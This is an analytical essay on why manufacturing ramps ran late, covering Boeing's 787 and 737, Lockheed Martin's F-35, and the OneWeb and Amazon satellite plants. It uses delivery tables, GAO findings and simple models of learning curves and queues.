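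Boeing originally planned to deliver 112 aircraft by the end of 2009. That would have required about ten deliveries a month by December 2009, assuming a steady climb from one in May 2008. In April 2008 Boeing postponed the goal of ten a month to 2012, and in August 2009 it postponed it again, to late 2013.

Boeing delivered none of the 112 aircraft by the end of 2009, so the shortfall ratio for those two years is zero. It delivered 3 in 2011, 46 in 2012 and 65 in 2013, so cumulative deliveries passed 112 in the last weeks of 2013, four years late. Boeing raised production to ten a month in January 2014. Deliveries first averaged ten a month in the second quarter of 2014, when it delivered 30.

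The first full quarter at that rate would have been the first quarter of 2010 under the original plan, so the ramp was four and a quarter years late. It was only a few months late against the August 2009 schedule. If Boeing had delivered 112 aircraft by the end of 2009 and ten a month after that, it would have delivered 622 by March 2014. It had delivered 132, a shortfall of 490 aircraft, or 49 months of production at the promised rate.

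Deliveries did not reliably track production in these years. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 787 after batteries overheated on two aircraft. Boeing couldn't deliver any for about four months, but it kept building them and raised its production rate from five a month to seven over the year. It had also built dozens of aircraft before the first delivery, and some needed years of rework before an airline would take them.

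### Deferred production cost

Boeing's filings give an unusually clear record of how expensive the early aircraft were. The company uses programme accounting, in which it estimates the average cost of a large batch of aircraft and charges that average against each sale. If an early aircraft costs more than the average, Boeing doesn't report the excess as a loss. It carries it on the balance sheet as deferred production cost, in the expectation that later aircraft will cost less than the average. After $m$ aircraft, the balance is

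$$D_m = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (C_i - \bar{C})$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of aircraft $i$ and $\bar{C}$ is the estimated average over the whole batch. The balance grows until a new aircraft costs no more than the average, and then starts to fall.

| Date | Deferred production cost |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2012 | $15.9 billion |
| End of 2013 | $21.6 billion |
| End of 2014 | $26.1 billion |
| End of 2015 | $28.5 billion |
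| March 2016 | $28.7 billion |
| End of 2016 | $27.3 billion |

The balance peaked at about $28.7 billion in the first quarter of 2016, more than two years after Boeing reached ten aircraft a month. In 2013 Boeing had expected it to peak at about $25 billion. By March 2016 Boeing had delivered 393 aircraft out of an accounting batch of 1,300. To recover the balance, the remaining 907 had to cost about $32 million less per aircraft than the batch average.

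Only part of the $28.7 billion is the cost of a bad ramp, because any learning curve produces a balance of this kind. The following estimates assume that a 787 costs $120 million on average. If unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of output, the balance for a batch of 1,300 peaks at about $22 billion. If it falls 10%, which may be more realistic because Boeing buys so much of the aircraft at contracted prices, the peak is about $9 billion. On those assumptions, ordinary learning fails to explain between a quarter and two-thirds of the actual balance. In both cases, the balance peaks after about 390 to 440 aircraft, close to where the actual peak occurred.

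The balance also excludes $2.5 billion for the first three test aircraft, which Boeing charged to research and development in 2009 after deciding that it had modified them too heavily to ever sell them. It leaves out compensation to airlines and the money that partners lost while waiting for a higher production rate.

### Defects and the delivery halt, 2020–2022

Production kept rising after 2014, to 12 a month in 2016 and an announced rate of 14 in 2019. Some accounts put the peak at 13 a month, which matches average deliveries in 2019 (158 for the year, or 13.2 a month).

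Weak demand brought the production rate down at first. In October 2019 Boeing announced a cut to 12 a month, mainly because Chinese airlines were ordering few long-haul aircraft. The pandemic then stopped most international travel, and by the end of 2020 Boeing was planning for only five a month. It also decided to close the 787 line in Everett and do all final assembly in South Carolina. Everett built its last 787 in early 2021.

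The defects were a separate problem, and most of them involved very small gaps. Two composite sections never fit together perfectly, so workers fill the space between them with thin spacers called shims. Boeing's specification allowed gaps of up to five thousandths of an inch, or about 0.13 millimetres. If a larger gap remains, tightening the fasteners bends the material and leaves it under permanent stress, which could make it wear out early.

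In August 2020 Boeing told airlines to stop flying eight 787s. On these aircraft, shims of the wrong size in the rear fuselage coincided with an inner skin that wasn't smooth enough, and the combination meant that the joint might not withstand the highest load the design allowed for. Inspectors then found related faults elsewhere:

- In Salt Lake City, workers had clamped parts of the horizontal stabiliser together too tightly, which hid gaps they should have filled.
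- Sections of the fuselage skin were uneven in more places than the rear joint.
- In 2021, Boeing found gaps around the forward pressure bulkhead, near the nose.
- An Italian company that supplied Leonardo had made some titanium parts from the wrong material.

The FAA said none of the later faults was an immediate danger to aircraft in service. But Boeing couldn't hand over new aircraft that didn't match the approved design. It stopped deliveries in late October 2020, resumed them in March 2021 and stopped again in May, when the FAA questioned its method of inspection. The second halt ended on August 10, 2022, when Boeing delivered a 787 to American Airlines. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each 787.

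Boeing kept building 787s at a reduced rate during the halt in deliveries. In October 2021 it reported that it was building about two a month while it inspected and reworked aircraft, and that it would return to five a month "over time" once deliveries resumed (Boeing 2021). It expected the low rate and the rework to cost about $1 billion. Three months later it doubled that estimate and took a further charge of $3.5 billion, largely to compensate customers. By the summer of 2022 around 120 finished or nearly finished aircraft were in storage, and most needed repair.

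The 787 was an established product by August 2020, when Boeing had delivered nearly 1,000 of them, and many of those aircraft probably had these defects. Some of the 14 aircraft a month that Boeing built in 2019 therefore could not have been delivered under the inspections of 2022. A factory that met the specification could not have reached the full 2019 rate, so only part of the later drop in output was a loss of achievable speed.

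### From two a month to eight

| Period | 787s delivered | Average a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 158 | 13.2 |
| 2020 | 53 | 4.4 |
| 2021 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 2022 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | 73 | 6.1 |
| 2024 | 51 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | 88 | 7.3 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 22 | 7.3 |

The recovery was slower than the 2023 deliveries suggest. Boeing built fewer than five aircraft a month for most of that year but delivered six a month, because it was also repairing and delivering aircraft from storage. Deliveries fell by 30% in 2024, when fewer stored aircraft were left and seats and heat exchangers were in short supply.

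Boeing raised the 787 production rate in small steps. In October 2023 it was moving to five 787s a month and planned to reach ten in 2025 or 2026 (AviTrader, 2023). Two years later it was still stabilising production at seven (Boeing, 2025). It raised the rate to eight around the end of 2025, and in April 2026 it said production was still stabilising at that rate (Boeing, 2026).

The plan for ten a month in 2026 then slipped. In September 2026 Boeing said it had stabilised at eight and would go to ten in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9*. Chief executive Kelly Ortberg said that higher rates on both aircraft were taking longer than expected. If Boeing reaches ten a month in mid-2027, it will do so two and a half years after the start of the period it gave in 2023 and six months after the end.

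Boeing's third-quarter results, published on October 27, confirmed that the 787 "remains stable at a production rate of eight per month", as CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026* put it. Boeing delivered 161 airliners in the quarter, of which 22 were 787s (Orient Aviation, *Boeing reports 161 deliveries for three months to September 30*, 2026). Eleven more 787s followed in October (Catchpole, *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October*, 2026). The 33 deliveries from July to October average just over eight a month, so in October Boeing was probably catching up on aircraft it had already built rather than increasing output.

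CAPA's June report *Boeing continuing to target between 90 and 100 deliveries of 787 aircraft* gives Boeing's goal for 2026 in its title. Eight aircraft a month comes to 96 a year, so the goal was based on an unchanged rate.

Shortages of engines and seats helped to keep it there. Each airline chooses its own cabin, and the most expensive business-class seats have doors, screens and moving parts that regulators must approve for each design. If the seats are late, Boeing can finish everything else and still not deliver the aircraft. Engines are a harder limit, as they have been for the F-35 fighter, because their makers have to divide output between new aircraft and spares for those already flying. Boeing's mechanics cannot solve either shortage by working faster.

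### Why the old rate was hard to regain

Boeing took 14 months in the first ramp to go from five 787s a month, in November 2012, to ten, in January 2014. The same increase will take more than three years in the second ramp, in which Boeing was moving to five a month in October 2023 and will not reach ten before 2027.

One obvious explanation is that people forget. Boeing and its suppliers laid off or retired thousands of experienced workers in 2020. In a 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, the economist C. Lanier Benkard estimated that about 40% of the value of production experience disappeared within a year. That can be added to the learning curve by treating experience as a stock that decays:

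$$E_{t+1} = 0.61\,E_t + q_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the number of aircraft built in a year and $E_t$ is the remaining experience, measured in aircraft. If a factory builds 158 aircraft a year for a long time, its remaining experience settles at about 405. If it then builds two a month for two years, that falls to about 190. On a 20% learning curve, each aircraft would then take about 28% more labour than before.

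Lost experience can explain only part of the delay. With the same number of workers, 28% more labour per aircraft would reduce output from 14 a month to 11. Workers would also regain the lost experience as output recovered. Something else must have held the rate at eight or below.

Part of the answer is that Boeing no longer assembled 787s in Everett. In 2019 Everett and South Carolina each assembled about seven a month, so at eight a month South Carolina was slightly above its own old rate, while the company as a whole was still far below its own. Closing the Everett line saved money when demand was low, but returning to the old rate then required new construction. Boeing was putting up a second assembly building in South Carolina, which its finance chief, Jay Malave, expected to be complete in 2027. In its October 2026 results, Boeing reported $3.0 billion of capital spending in nine months,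 up from $2.0 billion a year earlier, and named Charleston as one of the two main sites for recent investment.

That doesn't explain the slow climb to seven, a rate South Carolina had managed before. Repairs to stored 787s slowed it by taking experienced mechanics away from new aircraft, and Boeing didn't clear those 787s until about the start of 2025. Suppliers also had to hire and train again, after several years of spreading their factories' fixed costs over very few sections. Leonardo, which still makes the centre fuselage, was losing money on this work, but its losses shrank as the 787 rate rose, according to *Hochlauf der Boeing-787-Produktion entlastet Leonardo*, a November 2026 article on the German site airliners.de.

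Boeing also chose to go slowly. Before Ortberg joined in 2024, the company had years of quality problems that critics blamed on raising production rates too quickly, according to KSL's *Boeing share price plummets with slower 737 production and free cash flow* (2026). It now waits for each rate to stabilise before moving to the next. Outsiders cannot tell how much faster it could have gone, because Boeing would report that it was stabilising at eight whether it was short of parts or being careful.

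Boeing had lost a factory, was under tighter inspection and had weaker suppliers, so the second ramp is an imperfect test of how fast a trained organisation can return to an old rate. But these are common consequences of a long stoppage, and they are a reason to doubt that a factory can return at any time to a rate it has reached before. The design and most of the tooling survived the halt, but Boeing had to rebuild the workforce and the supply of parts.

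An established line can also stop for lack of one part. Boeing has built the current 777 freighter since 2009, but in 2026 a dispute with Vaero, a small company in Florida, halted production for nearly two months. Vaero was the only supplier of a kit of ribs for the rear edge of the wing. Boeing put the cost at up to $6.5 million a day, according to Catchpole (2026) in *Boeing supplier dispute has halted 777 freighter production for two months*. The companies settled in late September, but production had not restarted a month later. Boeing was trying to bring the work in-house, as it had done with parts of the 787.

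### Reaching 47 737s a month and holding it

Boeing was also increasing production of its smaller 737 in 2026, from 42 a month to 47. The increase began in the second quarter, according to Boeing (2026), and in July the company forecast that the factory would build 47 a month that summer. In September Ortberg said the line was running at that rate but added, "we are not stable yet at 47 a month". On the October results call, he said Boeing would not be able to show until 2027 that it could maintain the rate, according to EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026).

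Boeing itself drew this distinction between a burst rate and a sustained rate. Deliveries support the cautious reading. Boeing delivered an average of 41 737s a month in the third quarter, 124 in total, and the number fell to 32 in October. The company said it would miss its goal of 500 for the year.

The bottleneck was the wing, which Boeing makes itself and couldn't build fast enough. Boeing's next target is 52 aircraft a month in the second half of 2027. To reach it, Boeing needs steady wing production, enough fuselages from the former Spirit plant in Wichita, and approval for a new assembly line in Everett, where it used to build the 787.

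## F-35 fighter production

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin assembles mainly in Fort Worth, Texas, with an engine from Pratt & Whitney. It comes in three versions: the F-35A for ordinary runways, the F-35B, which can land vertically, and the F-35C for aircraft carriers. The Pentagon plans to buy 2,470 of them, and 19 other countries are partners or customers. Lockheed has long had more orders than it could fill on time, so weak demand can't explain its late deliveries.

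The Pentagon decided from the start to buy F-35s in quantity before engineers had finished testing the design, whereas Boeing never meant to roll out an empty 787.

### Concurrency

Concurrency means building a product in quantity while engineers are still developing and testing its design. Lockheed began producing the F-35 in 2006, the year a test aircraft first flew, and had delivered about 280 aircraft by the time developmental flight tests ended in 2018.

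The Pentagon had reasons to start production early. Its older fighters were wearing out, allies that had helped pay for development wanted aircraft soon, and factory workers would gain experience sooner. Officials also expected to find most design faults with computer models before flight testing. In 2012, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, said this expectation had been wrong and called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice".

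When a test reveals a fault, Lockheed has to change the design for new aircraft, and mechanics have to retrofit the ones it has already built. The cost depends heavily on how late the fault appears. If yearly output rises by $a$ aircraft every year, the number built after $T$ years is

$$N = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,T^2$$

With $a = 15$, a fault that appears after two years affects 30 aircraft, and one that appears after six years affects 270. Metal fatigue tends to appear late because a test rig has to simulate years of flying to produce it. In 2010 a bulkhead in an F-35B test airframe cracked after about 1,500 simulated hours, although the aircraft is meant to last 8,000. The Pentagon's testing office later warned that some early F-35Bs might last only 2,100 hours.

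In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, put the cost of retrofitting the first ten yearly batches at about $1.7 billion. That is about 1% of the $163 billion by which the programme's estimated cost grew between 2001 and 2012, but retrofits are only the most visible cost of concurrency. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) names concurrency and a lack of adequate knowledge as the major causes of the programme's cost growth and delays.

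Faults from this period were still unresolved in 2025. Lockheed has to ask permission to deliver an aircraft that doesn't fully meet its contract specification. Since the tenth production batch in 2018, it has delivered aircraft with an average of about 40 major deviations from specification each. Of 830 different deviations, 475 were still open in March 2025, some after 15 years. Programme officials told GAO that the deviations were largely a result of concurrency, and in June 2025 they requested over $283 million, partly to correct some of them.

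By building F-35s before testing was finished, the US and its allies got several hundred aircraft years earlier than if they had waited. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in July 2015, almost three years before the developmental flight tests ended. Whether that was worth the cost depends partly on how useful the early aircraft were before their retrofits.

### Planned and actual rates

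In 2002 the Pentagon planned to buy 1,591 F-35s for US forces through 2017, according to GAO's June 2012 report *Joint Strike Fighter*. By 2012 it had cut that number to 365, and Congress eventually funded about 360, or about 23% of the original plan. That plan averaged about 133 aircraft a year from 2006 for US forces alone. Lockheed didn't deliver that many in a year to all customers combined until 2019, when it delivered 134.

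This shortfall reflects an unrealistic plan more than a slow factory. The Pentagon cut its orders three years in a row from 2010, largely to limit the number of aircraft that would need retrofits, so Lockheed had fewer aircraft to build.

The full-rate production decision also slipped. Under US rules, a weapons programme buys limited quantities until it has passed realistic combat tests, and a senior official then approves full-rate production.

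| Date of plan | Expected full-rate decision |
| --- | --- |
| 2001 | 2012 |
| 2007 | 2013 |
| 2010 | 2016 |
| 2012 | 2019 |
| **What happened** | March 2024 |

The full-rate production decision came 12 years later than first planned and five years later than the 2012 plan. Much of the last delay was due to a simulator that the Pentagon needed for combat tests it couldn't run in the open air. The decision is a poor measure of the ramp because Lockheed had already delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under what the Pentagon still called low-rate production. It also delivered fewer aircraft in the year of the decision than in 2021.

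A better benchmark is the schedule that Lockheed and the Pentagon agreed to in September 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted production. The table compares that schedule with deliveries. The delivery figures come from Navy Times' *Lockheed delivered record 191 F-35s as it cleared out TR-3 backlog*, except for the 2022 total.

| Year | Agreed in September 2021 | Delivered | Shortfall ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
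| 2021 | 133 to 139 | 142 | at least 1.02 |
| 2022 | 151 to 153 | 141 | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| 2023 | 156 | 98 | 0.63 |
| 2024 | 156 | 110 | 0.71 |
| 2025 | 156 | 191 | 1.22 |

### TR-3 and the parked aircraft

Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a $1.9 billion upgrade that gives the F-35 a faster central computer, more memory and a new set of sensors. Most of Block 4, a larger package of new weapons and functions, depends on it. Lockheed introduced the TR-3 hardware on the production line before the software worked properly, which repeated the original gamble on concurrency.

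Three parts of the upgrade were late. The central computer's design was immature, and its supplier delivered too few units, late and with quality problems. The new sensors, which give the pilot a view all around the aircraft and detect missiles, were still in testing in 2025. The software was unstable on the ground and in flight, with faults in the radar and cockpit displays, and test pilots found that it didn't always start.

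In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting aircraft with the new hardware. Lockheed kept building them and parked them at its own sites. This kept workers and suppliers busy, but the software problem left Lockheed with a growing stock of nearly finished fighters. Mechanics could do the 787's travelled work at the aircraft, but nobody at Fort Worth could finish a parked F-35 until programmers elsewhere had fixed its software.

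The Pentagon started accepting the aircraft again in July 2024, with what Defense One (2025) described as a "truncated" version of TR-3. Pilots could train in them but not fly them in combat. Officials accepted them partly because they thought it too risky to leave possibly more than 100 aircraft parked at the contractor's sites. They withheld about $5 million per aircraft, roughly 6% of the price of an F-35A, until Lockheed met certain conditions.

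By May 2025 the Pentagon had accepted 174 F-35s that were not combat-capable, about nine in ten of the 190 Lockheed had delivered since the start of 2024. The 2024 delivery figures therefore overstate the number of usable aircraft by far more than they understate the number assembled. GAO reported that Lockheed planned to start delivering combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years late.

The share of time in which US F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38% in fiscal 2021 to 25% in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Spare parts and corrosion were part of the reason, but Air Force officials also blamed new jets that couldn't perform their missions because their software was late, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

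A similar problem then arose with the radar. By June 2026 Lockheed had delivered six F-35Bs to the Marine Corps without one because a new model was late (Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars*). All six still count as deliveries. According to *Six brand new F-35Bs entered service without radar* (Udinmwen, 2026), the aircraft carry ballast in place of the radar, and the new model won't be available until 2028.

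### Late aircraft, late engines and missing parts

In September 2025 GAO published its findings on how late the contractors had been.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft delivered | 98 | 110 |
| Aircraft delivered late | 89 | 110 |
| Average delay per aircraft | 61 days | 238 days |
| Average delay per engine | 68 days | 155 days |

TR-3 was the main cause of the late aircraft in 2024, but missing parts also contributed. In February 2025 the final stage of the production line was short of more than 4,000 parts, twice the usual number. Over 1,600 of these shortages involved TR-3 hardware. About 2,400 did not, so the line would have been short of more parts than usual even with perfect software.

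In October 2024, 87 suppliers, or 27% of the total, were late with 361 different parts. One of the most troublesome parts, a flap on the front of the wing that Lockheed makes itself, had been delaying production since 2023. In February 2025, Lockheed had so many incomplete aircraft that 52 of them no longer fitted on the line and had to be stored until their parts arrived.

Pratt & Whitney delivered 123 engines in 2024, all of them late. Because its suppliers were slow, it was starting to assemble engines four months behind schedule. In earlier years, a shortage of working engines had grounded some F-35s already in service, but GAO found that the late deliveries had not yet affected the production of new aircraft, probably because the airframes were even later. Each F-35 has one engine, so 123 engines a year can't support 156 aircraft a year, and engines could become the next bottleneck if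 Lockheed solved its own problems.

### Fees for late delivery

The Pentagon paid both contractors extra to deliver on time. Under the contract for batches 12 to 14, Lockheed could earn part of the fee for an aircraft up to 60 days late, but the amount fell each day. For batches 15 to 17, the limit was originally 75 days, including 15 days with no reduction. Lockheed earned a large share of the on-time fee for batches 13 and 14, even though it delivered many of the aircraft late. The exact sums are confidential.

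A fee that shrinks daily gives the contractor a reason to deliver an aircraft 20 days late instead of 50, but the incentive ends once the fee reaches zero. Suppose the fee is $600,000 and falls evenly to zero over 60 days. Each day of delay costs the contractor $10,000 until day 60 and nothing after that. By 2024 the average aircraft was 238 days late, so a fee of this kind could no longer encourage faster delivery.

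Once officials saw that Lockheed would earn almost none of the fee for on-time delivery of batches 15 to 17, they changed the contract to redirect over $100 million to software laboratories and a similar amount to TR-3 repairs, hardware, sensors and test equipment. GAO objected that this gave Lockheed a second chance at money the government could have kept. But the money went towards addressing the causes of the delay, and a fee Lockheed could not earn would not have changed its behaviour. The stronger objection is that Lockheed faced little financial risk if it delivered late.

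Pratt & Whitney's contract rewarded it for passing quality tests and for keeping assembly hours down. It earned between 37% and 78% of the fees available for batches 14 to 16, which came to tens of millions of dollars. Penalties for late engines were only a little over $10 million. Assembly hours are a poor target when an engine is waiting for parts, because the hours can fall while the delivery date slips.

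### Planning for 153 aircraft a year

The Pentagon planned for about 153 F-35s a year, including those for other countries. Officials told GAO that the production line could make at most 156, and Lockheed gives the same figure. The planned rate was well above what Lockheed had ever delivered in a year. GAO criticized the Pentagon for continuing to plan around the stated capacity after suppliers had shown that they couldn't support it. The Pentagon's long-term plan showed no reduction in output until 2032.

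GAO's criticism is stronger than the small gap between 153 and 156 suggests, because late aircraft form a queue. The average length of a queue is the rate at which units join it multiplied by the average time they wait:

$$L = \lambda W$$

If 153 aircraft fall due each year and each is 238 days late, about 100 are overdue at any time. The actual number at the start of 2025 was 94. To shorten this backlog, Lockheed has to deliver aircraft faster than new ones fall due. A line that makes 156 a year against 153 due gains three a year, so it would need about 31 years to clear 94 aircraft. Lockheed could clear the backlog much faster in 2025 only because it had already built, or mostly built, the aircraft in it.

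GAO recommended that the Pentagon assess how many aircraft Lockheed could deliver on time and adjust the schedule. It acknowledged that changing contracted quantities can add costs. But building fewer new aircraft would leave suppliers more capacity to make spare parts for those already flying.

The Pentagon agreed with this recommendation and with another to rethink the fees, but it named no new action for either and said it would continue to evaluate both. GAO replied that it didn't expect past practices to produce better results. The Pentagon only partly agreed with a recommendation to build a proper system for tracking deviations from specification, and promised to review the options.

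Lockheed disputed that the upgrade was unfinished, telling Defense One that it had completed the design, building and testing of all the TR-3 configurations that supported its contract. That can be true even though most of the new aircraft couldn't fight, because Lockheed was describing its contract work and GAO was describing what the aircraft could do. The company also told Task & Purpose that the F-35 was "combat-proven" and the most affordable option for the US and its allies. Neither claim rebuts the finding that every aircraft in 2024 was late.

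### The record deliveries of 2025

Lockheed Martin delivered 191 F-35s in 2025, far above its previous record of 142. In *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026), the company said production was running five times faster than that of any other allied fighter. It didn't say how many of the 191 jets it had built before 2025.

Bloomberg's *Lockheed’s Record F-35 Jet Deliveries Last Year Come With Caveat* (2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's contract management agency, 98 of the aircraft delivered in 2025 were due that year and 93 had been due in previous years. If about 153 aircraft were due in 2025, some 55 of those slipped into 2026. Lockheed would therefore have reduced the number of overdue aircraft but not eliminated it.

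The average over the whole disruption gives a better idea of what the factory can do. Lockheed delivered 399 aircraft from 2023 to 2025, or 133 a year. That is less than it delivered in either 2021 or 2022, and 15% below the 156 a year it had promised. Hemler, in *Record F-35 Deliveries Bolstered by Catch-Up*, writes that production hovered around 156 a year during this period. At that rate, Lockheed would have built 468 aircraft and still had 69 waiting at the end of 2025, but Hemler also writes that it reportedly delivered the last of the parked aircraft in May 2025. More likely, the line ran below 156 a year, or it held a growing number of aircraft that lacked parts.

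Lockheed's performance improved somewhat late in the year. It had delivered 80 aircraft by May, so it delivered 111 in the remaining seven months or so. That is about 16 a month, more than the 13 needed for a rate of 156 a year. But an unknown number of the 111 must have come from the 52 aircraft that were waiting for parts in February, so the line itself produced fewer than 16 a month. The record therefore came mainly from releasing late aircraft, though production may also have recovered modestly.

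A company that holds back a hundred fighters for a year can then spend another year delivering them at an elevated rate, so even a full year of deliveries can give a misleading picture of its production rate.

### Deliveries and plans in 2026

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. In its July *Form 8-K* (2026), Lockheed Martin attributed $475 million of extra quarterly sales to more work on F-35 production contracts, which suggests a busier factory but doesn't show how many aircraft customers accepted. Lockheed had delivered more than 1,340 aircraft in total by about the middle of the year, according to Aero Corner's *Lockheed Martin Says It Can Hold F-35 Production at 156 Jets*. In January, the company had put the worldwide fleet at almost 1,300. These totals are too rounded to give a yearly rate, though they don't suggest a repeat of 2025.

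GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) has no separate assessment of the F-35, but it shows that the Pentagon still starts programmes before the technology is ready. Of 40 programmes that joined a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies. GAO also saw continued delays across the largest programmes as a sign that schedules were too optimistic.

On October 22, 2026, the Pentagon and Lockheed announced a ten-year framework for at least 850 F-35s for US forces, which Congress must still approve and fund (Scanlon, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*, 2026). Production would stay at 156 a year, including aircraft for other countries, for ten yearly batches, according to EconoTimes' *Pentagon, Lockheed Set 10-Year Framework for At Least 850 F-35s* (2026). Lockheed would invest at least $7 billion of its own money in the programme.

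Lockheed argues that yearly contracts have strained its suppliers, and that a long commitment would let them invest in more capacity. That is plausible, since a small supplier has little reason to buy machines for orders that may not come. But the framework sets output at the line's full stated capacity for a decade, which leaves no spare capacity to catch up after another problem like TR-3.

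## Satellite factories at OneWeb and Amazon

OneWeb and Amazon both set out to build several internet satellites a day, in an industry that usually built a few a year. Their satellites fly in low orbits, where each one covers a small part of the Earth, so a network needs hundreds to give continuous service. The satellites are useless until they are launched. Launch delays can hold up finished satellites, as a later stage did with the F-35s parked at Fort Worth, and can also give the company a reason to slow production.

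### OneWeb's Florida plant

OneWeb planned a network of 648 satellites. In 2016 the company and its joint-venture partner, Airbus, announced a factory next to the Kennedy Space Center that would build 15 satellites a week, or three every working day. They broke ground in March 2017 and planned to start production around the beginning of 2018. The plant opened in July 2019, about a year and a half late, and by then its stated capacity was two satellites a day.

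Part of the delay came from the design. OneWeb's first launch slipped from spring 2018 to February 2019, and the company said it was using the time for more testing and better components. Those first satellites came from a pilot line in Toulouse, which Airbus had set up to find faults before the Florida plant started. Suppliers also struggled to go from making a few parts a year to making several a day. It's hard to say how much each problem contributed, because suppliers can't mass-produce a part until engineers stop changing it, so a redesign can delay deliveries months later.

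By early 2020 OneWeb said it was producing up to two satellites a day. At two every working day since it opened, the plant would have built about 350 by late March. By then OneWeb had launched 68 satellites built in Florida. Even if another hundred were waiting for rockets, the plant had averaged less than one a day.

OneWeb filed for bankruptcy on March 27, 2020, after its main investor, SoftBank, declined to put in more money. Launches stopped for nine months, and the factory stopped for much of that time. The British government and the Indian company Bharti bought OneWeb in November, and launches resumed in December. The lost output of 2020 is therefore weak evidence of how fast the plant could build, since OneWeb, its only large customer, couldn't pay.

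OneWeb launched 284 satellites in 2021, about 5.5 a week, or 36% of the rate announced in 2016. But they flew in batches of 34 or 36 on eight Russian Soyuz rockets, so the supply of rockets may have limited the pace. It certainly did in 2022, when OneWeb lost access to Soyuz after Russia invaded Ukraine, and 36 finished satellites were stranded in Kazakhstan. OneWeb launched nothing from mid-February until October, when it switched to Indian rockets and later SpaceX's. It completed the network in March 2023 with 618 satellites in orbit.

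OneWeb probably never sustained 15 satellites a week, and it had little reason to, because at that rate the plant would have built the whole network in about ten months and then run out of work.

### Amazon's claims for Kirkland

Amazon's network, called Project Kuiper until November 2025 and now Amazon Leo, is five times as large. Its first generation has 3,232 satellites, which Amazon builds in Kirkland, Washington. In 2022 Amazon said the plant would be able to build "as many as four satellites per day". After the plant opened in April 2024, Amazon raised the figure to five a day "at peak capacity". In March 2026 Amazon said the plant could build up to 30 a week.

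| Year of claim | Claim | Per five-day week | Per seven-day week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | up to four a day | 20 | 28 |
| 2024 | up to five a day | 25 | 35 |
| 2026 | up to 30 a week | 30 | 30 |

The rate claimed in 2026 could be higher or lower than the one claimed in 2024, depending on how many days a week the plant works. Amazon didn't give a date for reaching the rate in any of the three claims, so we can't calculate a ramp delay for Kirkland. Amazon did give launch dates, which it missed.

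### The first 27 satellites

Amazon took over an empty building in Kirkland in December 2022 and spent 15 months converting it. The director of production told Ars Technica that the layout needed changing as soon as the plant opened, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Amazon built 1000 satellites. Only 396 are in orbit* (2026).

When Amazon formally opened the plant in June 2024, it postponed the first launch of operational satellites to the fourth quarter of that year (Reim, *Amazon Unveils Project Kuiper Sat Factory, Delays First Launch*). The launch took place on April 28, 2025 (Payload, *FCC Gives Amazon Leo More Time to Launch*). It carried 27 satellites on an Atlas V, a rocket that had been flying since 2002.

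The satellites seem to have been the bottleneck for this first launch. The plant took six months to make its first 27, according to *Amazon builds 1,000th satellite, says space internet service is weeks away* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amazon had also changed the design. Its two prototypes worked when they flew in October 2023, but the company told regulators that the mission led to "unexpected re-engineering", which delayed mass production by nine months, according to SatNews.

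Amazon blames rockets for some of this too. It had planned to launch the prototypes in early 2023 on Vulcan, a new rocket from United Launch Alliance (ULA), but Vulcan wasn't ready, and Amazon eventually moved them to ULA's Atlas V. When prototypes fly late, engineers find out late what they have to change, so a shortage of rockets can slow a factory years before it has anything to ship. Amazon would still have had to do the re-engineering if the rockets had been on time, but it could have started sooner.

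### Finished satellites and no rockets

Amazon planned more than 20 launches for 2025 and completed seven. Its licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the use of radio frequencies in the US, required it to deploy half its network, or 1,616 satellites, by July 30, 2026. By January 30 of that year, it had launched 180. That day, it asked the FCC to move the deadline to July 2028 or waive it, citing a "shortage in the near-term availability of launches", according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Seeks FCC Extension of Satellite Deadline, Lacks Rockets* (2026).

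Amazon's own choices contributed to the shortage. In 2022 it bought most of its launches on Vulcan, Europe's Ariane 6 and Blue Origin's New Glenn, none of which had flown. It bought none from SpaceX, whose Falcon 9 was flying regularly. A 2023 shareholder lawsuit alleged that the rivalry between Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk was the reason, but there was also a commercial case for avoiding SpaceX, which is Amazon's main competitor in satellite internet. Amazon bought three Falcon 9 launches in December 2023 and ten more later.

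In its March 2026 update, Amazon said it had "adjusted weekly production targets to reflect launch vehicle readiness and availability", although it was still building several satellites a day. It had more than 200 satellites stacked for launch in Florida and was preparing another batch in French Guiana.

| Date | Built | Launched successfully | Built and waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 28, 2025 | at least 27 | 27 | not published |
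| January 30, 2026 | not published | 180 | not published |
| Mid-March 2026 | at least 412 | 212 | more than 200 |
| June 8, 2026 | not published | 331 | not published |
| October 8, 2026 | 1,000 | 396 | about 600 |
| December 2, 2026 | more than 1,000 | 432 | about 600 or more |

Amazon told the FCC in January that it would have about 700 satellites in orbit by July 30. In June it had 396, about 57% of that forecast, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Amazon Leo Deadline Waiver* (2026).

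One cause was the explosion of a New Glenn rocket on its launch pad during an engine test on May 28. Amazon had booked 24 launches on New Glenn, enough for over 1,100 satellites (Rivera, 2026, *FCC Grants Amazon Leo a Lifeline on Satellite Rollout*). Vulcan was also out of service because of a nozzle fault in its boosters. The number of Amazon satellites in orbit didn't rise between July and late November.

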